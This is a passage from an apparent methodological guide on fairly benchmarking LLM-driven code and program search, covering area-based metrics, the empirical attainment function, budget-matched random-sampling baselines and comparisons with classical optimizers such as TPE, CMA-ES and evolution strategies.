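Complete logs make the update easy, since anyone can look up when each run first reached the new target. But runs that stopped as soon as they matched the old record all count as failures at the new target, even though some might have beaten the old record with a few more evaluations. To treat the methods equally, the team has to continue or repeat these runs.

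### One number for a whole curve

A team that wants to rank many methods, or tune one automatically, may need to reduce each curve to a single number, usually an area. With a fixed budget, the area under the best-so-far curve is large if the method finds good solutions early and keeps improving.

Researchers in mixed-integer programming, where some variables have to be whole numbers, use a version called the *primal integral*. At each moment, they compute the gap between the best solution so far, x, and the best possible one, x*:

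|x − x*| / max(|x|, |x*|)

The gap is 0 at the optimum, and usually 1 while the solver has no valid solution. Its average over the whole run is the primal integral divided by the running time, and lower is better. Berthold's *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics* explains this average as the expected quality of the solution if the user stops the run at an arbitrary moment. A best-known value can replace the optimum in the formula, as the textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* allows in its definition of the gap.

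Very different runs can have the same average gap. Suppose method E stays 10% away from the best-known value throughout, while method F is 20% away for the first half of the budget and then matches it. Both average 10%. If we had stopped at half the budget, E would have ranked first, with an average gap of 10% against 20% for F. If we had doubled the budget and both methods had kept their final gaps, F would have ranked first, with 5% against 10% for E. So the ranking depends on the budget, as it does for final scores, though this is less obvious.

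Area measures are also poor for identifying runs that match or set records. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, an arrangement of 592 spheres is only 0.17% short of 593. A run that finds 592 almost at once and never improves therefore has an average gap of about 0.17%. Another run might have no valid arrangement for the first 1% of its budget, which counts as a 100% gap, and then find 593. It would match AlphaEvolve's record, but its average gap would be 1%, about six times the first run's. The primal integral suits people who need a decent solution quickly, but it is close to useless for judging a search for new records.

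The choice of mean can also change how solvers rank when results are averaged over many problems. GAMS's *Expanding the focus introducing the MIPfeas benchmark* (2026) compares solvers on 233 problems with a limit of 600 seconds, and sets the gap to 2 while a solver has no valid solution. In the October 2026 results, a research solver called ReXi had an arithmetic mean of 0.150, worse than the three commercial solvers' average of 0.104. By geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very bad results, ReXi was better, with 0.0103 against 0.0122.

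The penalty explains much of ReXi's poor arithmetic mean. ReXi found no valid solution for ten problems, and these contribute 0.086 of its mean of 0.150. With a penalty of 1, they would have contributed half as much. GAMS, a software company, has a good reason for the higher penalty, since a business with no usable plan is worse off than one with a poor plan. But whether ReXi ranks above or below the commercial average depends on the kind of mean, and a reader who saw only one mean wouldn't know that.

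A new record also changes these averages, because it increases every gap. If two methods have average gaps of 1% and 2%, and the new record adds one percentage point to both, the gaps become 2% and 3%, so the second is now one and a half times the first instead of twice. Measuring the area from a fixed poor score, such as the starting program's, avoids this problem.

### The empirical attainment function

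We can compute the share of runs that reached each score within each budget, instead of reducing the curves to one number. This is the *empirical attainment function*. In the earlier example with limits of 1,000 evaluations, its value for the target score at 500 evaluations is 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. At 1,000 evaluations, it is still 0.4 for A but 0.8 for B. The function also covers every other score, and is usually drawn as a map with budget on one axis, score on the other, and darker shading where more runs reached that score within that budget.

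A vertical slice through the map gives the distribution of scores at one budget. A horizontal slice gives the distribution of runtimes for one target, without simulated restarts. The line where the share equals one half is a median anytime curve, and the lines for 25% and 75% show how much the runs vary.

López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, prove that COCO's multi-target distribution approximates that function. At any budget, the distribution equals the attainment function averaged over the chosen targets. As the number of evenly spread targets grows, it approaches the average over the whole range of scores. The total area under the attainment function equals the average area for the individual runs, measured from a fixed poor score. So a team that wants only the area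 can compute it for each run and take the mean, without choosing targets.

They also ranked 211 algorithms on COCO's ten-variable problems to test how much the choice of targets matters. Replacing the attainment function with COCO's usual 51 targets moved an algorithm by about 0.6 places on average, and using only five targets moved it by about 1.5. These changes are small in a field of 211, but they could change which of two closely ranked algorithms comes first. More targets didn't always help, since 25 targets gave a ranking slightly closer to the exact one than 51 did.

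Subtracting one method's map from another's shows where each is better. On one COCO function, López-Ibáñez and colleagues found that the optimizer BFGS was ahead between 50 and about 3,200 evaluations, and CMA-ES was ahead after that. An area measure would have combined both periods into one number.

The attainment function takes more computing and storage than a list of targets, but the amounts are modest. López-Ibáñez and colleagues processed 1,295 sets of runs in about seven minutes on one processor, after reducing each run to 50 points. Researchers still have to choose the range of scores and decide whether to use a logarithmic scale before calculating an area.

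If half of the runs reach 2.5 within 100 evaluations and half reach 2.6 within 1,000, the map also doesn't show whether these are the same runs. It makes sense to let slow runs continue if the fast starters usually get stuck, and to abandon slow runs early if the fast starters usually finish well. A second-order version of the function gives the share of runs that reached both points, which can also be computed from the individual curves in the log.

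## Random sampling and restarts at equal cost

A *budget-matched baseline* is a simpler method given the same budget, in the same unit, as the method under test. For LLM-driven search, the simplest one is independent sampling from the same model. Comparing the two shows how much of the search method's score comes from having many tries with a good model and how much the search procedure adds.

Suppose a single program from some model scores 40 on average. With a budget of $20, independent sampling from that model reaches 70 and an evolutionary search reaches 76. Of the 36 points gained by the evolutionary search, 30 come from trying many times and only six from the search procedure. If a paper reported only the 40 and the 76, readers would be likely to credit evolution with all 36. The six-point advantage applies only to that model, task and budget. With $200, independent sampling might catch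 up or fall further behind.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni and colleagues describe two baselines, each short enough to fit in one file of Python. One is independent sampling:

1. Write a prompt that states the task, the form of the answer and the time limit.
2. Ask the model for a complete program, with enough randomness in its settings that the replies differ.
3. Score the program, and charge its cost to the budget even if it crashes.
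4. Repeat until the budget runs out, and report the best program.

The other is *sequential conditioned sampling*, or sequential sampling for short, which shows the model some of its earlier programs:

1. Generate 20 programs by independent sampling.
2. For each program in the next generation, pick three at random from those that ran successfully in the previous one, and add them and their scores to the prompt.
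3. After ten generations, restart from scratch with the budget that remains.

Sequential sampling doesn't select programs by score, so a poor program that runs is as likely to enter the prompt as a good one. The model can see the scores of all three programs in the prompt, though, and may build on the best. Restarts limit the damage when every program in a trial shares the same bad idea. Longer prompts make each program more expensive, so sequential sampling generates fewer programs for the same money. It is also slower, because each generation has to wait for the one before.

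A third baseline, greedy search, always asks the model to improve the best program so far. Comparing neighbouring methods on this ladder shows roughly what each ingredient adds:

| Method | Compared with | A gain comes mainly from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | A single sample | More tries |
| Sequential sampling | Independent sampling | Seeing earlier programs |
| Greedy search | Sequential sampling | Choosing programs by score |
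| The full system | Greedy search | Everything else, such as islands and adaptive rules |

Few papers run the full range of baselines. Some of the apparent disagreement over whether elaborate search helps arises because researchers have compared their systems with different baselines.

### What to keep equal

Comparing a system with a baseline isolates the effect of the search procedure only if both use the same model version, reasoning limit, prompt information, evaluator, starting program and budget. The budget should cover any extra calls the system makes to summarize results or plan its next step.

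Choosing an equal-cost baseline is more complicated when a system uses several models. A researcher can give the baseline the same models in the same proportions, which isolates the search procedure. Or the researcher can spend the baseline's whole budget on one model chosen in advance. The second comparison is more useful to a customer choosing between complete methods, but a difference in scores may come from the models rather than the search procedure.

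### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues ran both baselines and ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used the same minimal prompt and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 generations.

| Result against ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
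| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling therefore matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. These counts credit every tie to the baseline. If ties are credited to ShinkaEvolve instead, it matched or beat independent sampling on seven problems and sequential sampling on five. Sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve look about equally good, with average ranks of 1.8 and 1.9, while independent sampling was somewhat worse at 2.3.

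*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, the 2025 workshop version by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine. The newer version reports only four, so the older abstract makes random sampling look much stronger than the latest results do.

The scores themselves are more informative than the counts. On these four problems, higher is better:

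| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8892 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | 0.036 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1447 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 592 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the autocorrelation problem, a problem in mathematical analysis, ShinkaEvolve passed the old record and neither baseline did. The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling passed the old record on this problem and ShinkaEvolve didn't. The baselines also won on the last two problems, but all three methods' results there were poor, falling well short of the best that mathematicians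 already had.

The two ties don't show that any method is better either. One was on the uncertainty inequality, where the original formulation leaves only three numbers to choose. All three methods probably reached, or came very close to, the best value this formulation allows.

Both baselines stopped at 438 on the kissing number problem. Gideoni and colleagues had expected iterative methods to do better on such problems, because a model's first answers tend not to build on known constructions. On this problem, seeing earlier programs either didn't help or helped just enough to offset the higher cost per program.

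They also used the logs to compare the methods at budgets below $20. For each budget, they took ShinkaEvolve's best score so far and estimated the chance that a baseline would match or beat it for the same money. Both baselines compared well at every budget, especially the smallest. ShinkaEvolve starts slowly because it begins by editing an uninformative program, while the baselines write complete programs from the first call. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with ten for ShinkaEvolve.

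### How much the $20 result can support

The experiment has only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the baselines' programs, so they don't account for variation between ShinkaEvolve runs, which can be considerable. In the prompt experiment described earlier, ShinkaEvolve reached its published packing score in only one of three runs with the minimal prompt.

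The baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used the cheaper Flash and Flash Lite. ShinkaEvolve's programs were therefore slightly cheaper on average, which gave it more tries, but some of those tries came from weaker models. When Gideoni and colleagues counted evaluations instead of dollars, the baselines' chances of matching ShinkaEvolve fell only slightly, so the price per program is not the main explanation. A ShinkaEvolve run with only the Pro model might still have done better or worse.

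Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on four of the nine problems, but AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown.

A budget of $20 is modest, although it is more than the roughly $12 that ShinkaEvolve's best-known packing run cost. Gideoni and colleagues think their results would probably hold at much larger budgets. They cite a 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues on proving open mathematical theorems, which they describe as finding a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. This is encouraging for simple methods, but proving theorems is a different kind of task. The pipeline was also a simple form of evolution, so the result doesn't show that independent sampling would be competitive at those budgets.

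OpenEvolve did worse in the same study, with an average rank of 3.08 among the four methods on the six problems it completed. But it ran on OpenAI models because it often crashed with Gemini models, and it ran for 300 generations because it had no way to cap spending. Its result is therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison with ShinkaEvolve.

### Fifty programs and twenty-four hours

Gideoni and colleagues ran a second comparison on the ten problems in the small version of ALE-Bench. Each method generated 50 programs per problem, which sequential sampling split into five generations of ten. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems and had a higher average score.

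If two methods were equally likely to win each problem, a given one would win eight or more of ten about once in 18 such comparisons. The result is therefore decent evidence against ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but 50 programs is very few compared with the thousand or so that ALE-Agent generated per problem. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste part of a short search on small edits, or follow one poor idea for too long. Both might matter less in a longer search.

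They also tested on ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with a limit of 24 hours on one GPU. They compared against AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, and all methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | AIDE | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat AIDE | – | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Scores worth at least a bronze medal | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Scores worth at least a silver medal | 3 | 3 | 5 |

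AIDE's extra machinery gave it no clear advantage over sequential sampling, which won six comparisons and lost four, though that result doesn't show that sequential sampling is better. Independent sampling lost eight of the ten, which suggests that the model benefits from seeing earlier programs on these tasks. Even the "independent" samples relied on feedback, because first attempts almost never ran without errors. The team had to add a step in which the model debugs each program until it works, using several rounds of error messages.

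Gideoni and colleagues report that at least one baseline matched or beat the specialized system in every setting. Choosing the better of two baselines after seeing the results gives the simple methods two chances to do so. This makes little difference for the three comparisons here, because sequential sampling alone was competitive in all of them. A team planning a similar test should still name its main baseline before the first run.

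### EvoX and a search with random parents

Some of the best evidence that an elaborate search procedure can help comes from EvoX, a system that rewrites its own search strategy. It divides a run of 100 iterations into windows of ten. If the best score barely improves during a window, a language model reads statistics on the search so far and writes new rules for choosing programs and requesting changes.

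Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (*EvoX*, 2026) compared their optimizer, EvoX, with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, another open-source optimizer. On mathematical and systems tasks, each method got 100 iterations and three runs with each of two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They report that EvoX won on 96% of these benchmarks. On 172 problems from Frontier-CS, a collection of open-ended programming tasks, EvoX's median score was 75.5, compared with 56.2 for the best of the other frameworks.

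Those comparisons set one elaborate system against others, so they can't show whether any of them beats a simple method. The appendix to the EvoX paper has the missing comparison. EvoX begins every search with a strategy that picks earlier programs uniformly at random, and Liu and colleagues also ran that strategy alone for the full 100 iterations. It is close to sequential sampling without the restarts. Its average scores give these counts over all combinations of task and model:

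| Random parents had a better average than | Systems tasks (12 combinations) | Mathematical tasks (16 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 8 | 7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 9 | 5 |
| GEPA | 10 | 5 |
| EvoX | 2 | 0 |

On the systems tasks, picking parent programs at random usually worked better than three purpose-built frameworks. On one of these tasks, finding a cheap way to send data between cloud regions, the average cost with GPT-5 was 659 with random parents, 662 with EvoX, 690 with GEPA, 852 with OpenEvolve and 955 with ShinkaEvolve. Random choice did just as well as EvoX's adaptive strategy, but a comparison of only the four frameworks would make it look as if that strategy had solved a hard problem.

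EvoX had the better average in 26 of the 28 combinations. That is strong evidence that it improves on choosing parents at random at 100 iterations, even though some of the margins are tiny and each average covers only three runs. The gain may not come entirely from the evolving strategy, because EvoX can prompt the model for either a small refinement or a complete redesign, while the random strategy always uses the same general prompt.

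A budget of 100 iterations also doesn't count the calls that write new strategies. These should be few, since EvoX considers a change only once every ten iterations. Liu and colleagues report costs for one Heilbronn task, where EvoX and GEPA each needed less than $1 to pass a certain score, ShinkaEvolve needed $7.60 and OpenEvolve needed $15.40. They don't report the cost of choosing parents at random, and they didn't test independent sampling.

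The paper reports inconsistent scores for EvoX on a signal-processing task with GPT-5. The main results give an average of 0.711, ahead of GEPA's 0.689, but the appendix gives 0.658, which would put EvoX behind GEPA.

### Training the model during the search

In the systems discussed so far, the model stays fixed and only its prompts change. TTT-Discover also trains the model during the search, so that it becomes more likely to write programs similar to those that scored well. Changing a model's parameters while it works on a particular problem is called *test-time training*.

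*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares TTT-Discover with independent sampling on a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. The baseline used 25,600 independent samples (the paper prints 256,000, but gives theount as 50 × 512), the same number that TTT-Discover generates in 50 rounds of training with 512 samples each.

| Method | Training | Reuses earlier programs | Best running time (microseconds) |
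|---|---|---|---|
| Best human entry | – | – | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | Yes, favouring exceptional scores | Yes | 1,203 |
| Simple training | Yes, for the average score | No | 5,329 |
| Independent sampling | No | No | 5,352 |

With the same number of samples, TTT-Discover found a kernel more than four times as fast as the best one from independent sampling. The best independently sampled kernel was also nearly four times slower than the best human entry, so tens of thousands of tries did not match what learning from earlier results achieved. A very fast kernel may need many successive improvements that a model is extremely unlikely to make in one reply.

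Training alone can't explain TTT-Discover's gain, because simple training without reuse improved on independent sampling by less than half a percent. TTT-Discover used a different training objective and also reused earlier programs, and these two results can't show how much each change contributed.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, each figure comes from the best kernel in a run, with no measure of how much runs vary, although a fourfold difference is unlikely to be luck. Second, the trained methods cost more for the same number of samples because they also have to update the model. Independent sampling could have drawn more than 25,600 samples for the same money, but it did so poorly that a moderate increase probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

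Two systems' budgets can differ much more in samples than in dollars. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model, which generates suggestions for what to change. Its training used 3,840 samples, compared with 25,600 for the older TTT-Discover, and the runs cost about $120 and $283, respectively. It used 15% of the samples but about 42% of the money.

### Different baselines with the same name

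Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their independent samples "best-of-N". Other researchers use the same name for methods that use earlier results, so a reader has to check what a "best-of-N" baseline does.

In the study by Ellis and Castro, best-of-N is a form of greedy search. It takes the highest-scoring program and prompts the model five times to improve it before choosing again. The prompt also contains four other good programs and up to three recent attempts with their results. This search is fairly capable, so it is harder to beat than independent sampling, and a system that loses to it may still be much better than independent sampling.

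*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another kind of best-of-N, taking the best of 12 independent samples as a measure of each model's initial ability. The study then ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, with 300 candidates per run. Some models that were almost equal on the measure of initial ability ended the evolutionary search with very different results.

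Zhang and colleagues conclude that solving a problem directly and improving solutions are partly separate skills. They also found that models which made frequent small improvements did best. But 12 samples aren't a budget-matched baseline for 300. Two models with the same best score after 12 tries can differ widely after 300 if one occasionally produces an exceptional solution. Some of the gap they attribute to skill at improving solutions might therefore have appeared with independent sampling too, and 300 independent samples per model would have shown whether it did.

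### When adaptive search helps one model and hurts another

Ellis and Castro made more than 760 runs of 60 iterations each. They combined 12 models or groups of models with three search procedures: their greedy best-of-N, EvoX, and AdaEvolve, which keeps several populations and changes its behaviour when progress stalls.

One of the problems was to pack up to 10,000 small shapes made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. With Claude Opus 4.6, the greedy search had a median score of 21.5. EvoX's median was 46 points higher, and AdaEvolve's was five points lower. With GPT-5.4, the greedy median was 28.7, and AdaEvolve's was 29 points lower because eight of its eleven runs never produced a program that scored above zero. Every EvoX run with that model scored above zero. With the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, all three procedures ended near 44.

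Using equal iterations and a sensible baseline, a paper that tested only Claude Opus 4.6 with EvoX could have reported that adaptive search more than triples the score, while one that tested only GPT-5.4 with AdaEvolve could have reported that it drastically lowers the score. These are the most extreme pairs among many, so a repeat would probably find smaller effects, but there is clearly no consistent ranking.

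The ranking changed again on a knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the most valuable set of items within limits on weight and volume. Most combinations of model and search method eventually found the optimum, so Ellis and Castro compared their speed. With Claude Opus 4.6, AdaEvolve took a median of 12 iterations and the greedy search took 39. With GPT-5.4, AdaEvolve took 24 and the greedy search took 2. These medians cover only successful runs, so unlike the average runtime, they don't account for failures.

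On a third problem, all 286 runs scored zero. The models wrote more than 120,000 programs, many of them reasonable attempts, but the evaluator gave no credit for a partly valid solution. With such an evaluator, a tie between a baseline and an elaborate system is uninformative, because neither gets any signal to guide its search.

The generators didn't all use the same resources per iteration, since some were compound systems. The study also had no run of independent sampling, so we can't tell how much of the greedy search's score came from simply having 60 tries.

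### Thirty search procedures at equal budgets

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. A harness is the software around the model that decides which earlier programs to build on. They added components of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search method, but not its training, one at a time to a greedy baseline. They tested the resulting 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems with four open models, generating 3.1 million model replies in total.

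All harnesses got the same number of replies per run for a given model and problem: 1,600 with the two smallest models, 320 with GPT-OSS-20B and 160 with GPT-OSS-120B. The baseline prompted the model for several new versions of the best program so far, scored them, and continued from the new best. To measure how much luck contributed, the team ran this baseline 100 times on each problem with the smaller models and 30 times with the larger ones. They compared the best of five runs of each harness with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random from that pool.

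No harness was reliably better across the 12 combinations of model and problem. Keeping a larger set of top programs alone produced no significant gains. Occasionally picking a program at random from the whole history helped in some combinations and hurt in others. Tree search, which favours promising but rarely tried programs, helped in some cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem. Full versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than variants with only some of its parts.

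This supports Gideoni and colleagues' doubts about complexity with many more runs. It is also consistent with Ellis and Castro's conclusion that the best procedure depends on the model and the problem. But the models had between 3 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest got only 160 replies per run, so the results may not carry over to stronger models or much longer searches. The results also don't contradict the kernel result, because Gupta and colleagues left out the training that gave TTT-Discover part of its advantage there.

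Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the harness separately for each model and problem. The trial runs used to choose it count toward the budget, as with any tuning on the problem itself, so the best of five harnesses at $20 each should be compared with $100 of independent or sequential sampling.

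## Classical optimizers at equal cost

To find out whether a task needed a language model, a researcher has to run an optimizer that doesn't use one on the same task at the same cost. Comparing a search system with independent sampling can't show this.

### Five methods worth considering

*Local search with random restarts* begins at a random solution and makes small improvements until it finds no more. Then it starts again elsewhere and keeps the best result. If the score is a smooth function of some numbers, such as the positions and radii of circles, the program can follow its slope, and each start may take less than a second. The method suits tasks where evaluations are fast enough for thousands of starts.

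*Simulated annealing*, the method that did well against AlphaChip, escapes dead ends by sometimes accepting a worse solution. Under the usual rule, it accepts a change that worsens the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. It accepts a loss of 5 points 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 1. Annealing suits layouts, schedules and routes, which have no gradient to follow but do have obvious small changes to try, such as swapping two items.

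*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches over lists of numbers. It draws a batch of points from a normal distribution, scores them and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It also learns how far to step and in which directions to stretch the distribution, so it can follow a narrow diagonal ridge. CMA-ES is a good choice for up to perhaps a hundred continuous variables when the score is too jagged for methods that follow its slope and a few hundred evaluations or more can be run.

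*Tree-structured Parzen estimators*, or TPE, are popular for tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a machine-learning program. TPE divides the earlier trials into a good group and the rest, then looks for settings that are common in the good group and rare in the rest. It handles both numerical and categorical settings and suits tasks where each trial takes minutes or hours.

A *global solver* needs the task in the form of equations and inequalities. It splits the space of solutions into regions and calculates, for each region, a limit that no solution there can beat. It discards every region whose limit is worse than the best solution so far, and splits the others further. If no region is left, it has proved that its solution is optimal. If time runs out first, it returns a solution and a bound on how much better any other solution could be. Global solvers suit geometry and planning problems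 with a compact formula. They don't work for tasks like speeding up a program, where the only way to learn the score is to run the code.

### Nine methods on one training script

Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch has an LLM agent repeatedly edit the code that trains a small language model. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine optimizers on this task. Each optimizer made three runs with 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and each trial trained the small model for five minutes. All runs started from Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

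Eight of the nine optimizers could change only 14 hyperparameters, such as the model's depth, batch size and learning rates. Four of these were classical: TPE, CMA-ES, random search, and SMAC, which predicts scores with decision trees. Three relied on an LLM, and the eighth, Centaur, was a hybrid of CMA-ES and an LLM. The ninth was an agent that could freely rewrite the training code. Most of the LLM runs used the open model Qwen3.5-27B, but the team also tested the code-editing agent and Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6.

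| Method | Bits per byte | Standard deviation | Trials per run | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 340 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 334 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
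| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |

TPE beat random search by five times the standard deviation of either method's runs. But its lead of 0.0002 over the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 is well within noise, since the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019 with three runs each. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the classical methods without closing it, even with frontier models. For Opus 4.6, their data are just as consistent with a tie or a small lead for the agent.

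In Centaur, the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the LLM receives the proposal, the current state of CMA-ES and the recent results, and may substitute its own settings. CMA-ES learns from the result in either case. In one successful trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and the LLM changed it to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur's lead over TPE was 0.0029, a little over twice its standard error. With so few runs, that is suggestive but not conclusive. Ferreira and colleagues also say that Centaur with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model beats every classical method. That claim rests on another difference of 0.0002 from TPE.

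The share of trials given to the LLM may matter about as much as the choice of model. When the tiny model controlled 10% of trials instead of 30%, Centaur's score improved from 0.9766 to 0.9744, almost matching the Opus version. When Qwen 27B controlled 80%, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. These variations had only two runs each, and picking the best share from them means tuning on the test problem.

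### What the 24 hours leave out

The 24 hours cover only the training of the small model. Ferreira and colleagues left out the time the LLMs spent writing proposals because they wanted to compare the quality of the proposals separately from their cost. But an engineer has to pay for both the training and the proposals. TPE needs almost no computing to choose its next trial, while the code-editing agent writes out a complete training program about 300 times per run.

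The trial counts in the table are also misleading as a measure of budget. A trial that runs out of memory stops within 30 seconds, so a method that crashes often can fit more trials into the same time. Random search ran 568 trials per run, of which about 250 finished, while TPE ran 317, of which about 280 finished. If both had stopped after 317 trials, random search would have finished only about 140.

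TPE and the code-editing agent also searched different spaces. A script picked out the 14 hyperparameters, but the researchers set their ranges by hand, which gave TPE some expert help. The agent had no such ranges, but it could change anything in the training code. This freedom seems to have helped, because Qwen 27B scored 0.9814 when it could edit code and 0.9904, worse than random search, when it could not.

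The prompt may have limited the agent's performance, because it instructed the model to value a small improvement from deleting code above a large one from adding complexity. TPE only had to minimize the score.

Better models might also change the result. The code-editing agent's score improved from 0.9910 with the tiny Qwen model to 0.9814 with the 27B model and 0.9770 with Opus 4.6, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the 27B model, at 0.9826. A tie with a model from early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how later models would compare with TPE.

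### Fifty evaluations of an unknown function

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compared LLMs with CMA-ES and Centaur on tasks where knowledge of machine learning is no help. An optimizer had 50 evaluations to find the lowest value of an unknown function. The LLM saw only the allowed range and the scores of its earlier proposals. These are the average win counts for three models, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

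| Functions | Variables | LLM against CMA-ES | LLM against Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of simple functions | 2 | 82–18 | 81–19 |
| Equations from physical systems | 2 | 40–60 | 33–67 |
| Standard test functions | 2 | 26–22 | 23–25 |
| Standard test functions | 5 | 13–35 | 10–38 |

The LLMs mostly proposed points close to the best one they had found. This works on the random combinations, which have many low points, so a good one is usually nearby. But it works badly when the optimum is isolated, as in the physical systems. The models still did this when prompted to behave like a Bayesian optimizer, which explores uncertain regions.

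Fifty evaluations is a small budget for CMA-ES. With two variables, it normally draws six points at a time, so it could adjust its distribution only about eight times. These functions also cost almost nothing to evaluate, so CMA-ES could have made millions of evaluations for the price of 50 model calls. The 82–18 result therefore suggests that LLMs can be good at using scarce evaluations on this kind of function, but it isn't a reason to use an LLM when evaluations are cheap. With five variables, CMA-ES was ahead even at 50 evaluations, and Redko and colleagues report similar results at 75 and 100.

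The researchers also compared an LLM agent with MetaSchedule, a classical program that tunes GPU kernels. MetaSchedule makes random changes to a kernel, uses a statistical model to predict which versions will be fast, and times the most promising ones on the hardware. The two performed about equally well on a public benchmark with its usual input sizes. When the researchers made the inputs much smaller, MetaSchedule beat the agent on 65% to 71% of kernels, depending on the LLM.

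The budgets weren't matched, since the agent had up to five iterations and MetaSchedule ran with its default settings. The 65% to 71% therefore doesn't show which method is better on an equal budget. But the reversal is still informative, because each method kept the same settings at both sizes. Redko and colleagues suggest that LLMs know good parameters for common sizes and keep using them for unusual ones. In a separate test, three parameter values covered up to 78% of the matrix multiplication kernels the models wrote, whatever the input size.

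### A late win on circuits and a loss on proteins

When the budget is counted in evaluations, classical methods often start slowly and catch up later. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) shows this on a quantum computing task where the goal is to design a seven-qubit circuit that produces a low-energy state. Higher scores mean lower energy.

POETS itself trains a language model during the search and keeps 16 slightly different versions of it, so that their disagreement guides exploration. The team also tested EvoSearch, a simplified version of the FunSearch loop, and two classical methods. One was a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates earlier circuits. The other was an evolution strategy, which makes 16 altered copies of the best circuit so far and keeps the best of all 17. The scores are averages over 25 runs:

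| Method | 500 evaluations | 2,000 evaluations | 8,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSearch | 10.95 | 11.07 | 11.37 |
| POETS | 10.45 | 11.15 | 11.52 |
| Genetic algorithm | 9.89 | 11.12 | 12.92 |
| Evolution strategy | 10.10 | 11.54 | 12.93 |

At 500 evaluations, both LLM methods led. By 2,000 the evolution strategy was in front, and by 8,000 both classical methods were far ahead.

The early lead of the LLM methods nearly disappears if we measure the budget in time. EvoSearch took 19.4 seconds for each batch of 16 circuits, so its first 250 evaluations took about five minutes on a high-end GPU. The evolution strategy's time per batch rounds to 0.0 seconds, which means it took less than 0.05 seconds, so all 8,000 of its evaluations would take under half a minute.

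The second task was to design proteins that a standard formula rates as stable at high temperatures. Here POETS used ProtGPT2, a small language model trained on protein sequences:

| Method | 500 evaluations | 2,000 evaluations | 4,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| POETS, ProtGPT2 | 70.4 | 86.0 | 92.1 |
| EvoSearch, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5 | 68.8 | 95.8 |
| Evolution strategy | 7.6 | 47.7 | 72.3 |
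| Genetic algorithm | −10.6 | 16.4 | 35.3 |
| EvoSearch, Qwen3-8B | −3.9 | 20.7 | 26.9 |

Menet and colleagues attribute POETS's fast start to what ProtGPT2 had learned about biology. That seems right, because EvoSearch did worse than the evolution strategy when it used a general model more than ten times the size of ProtGPT2. The classical methods lost to a suitable model and to a very large one, but not to every language model.

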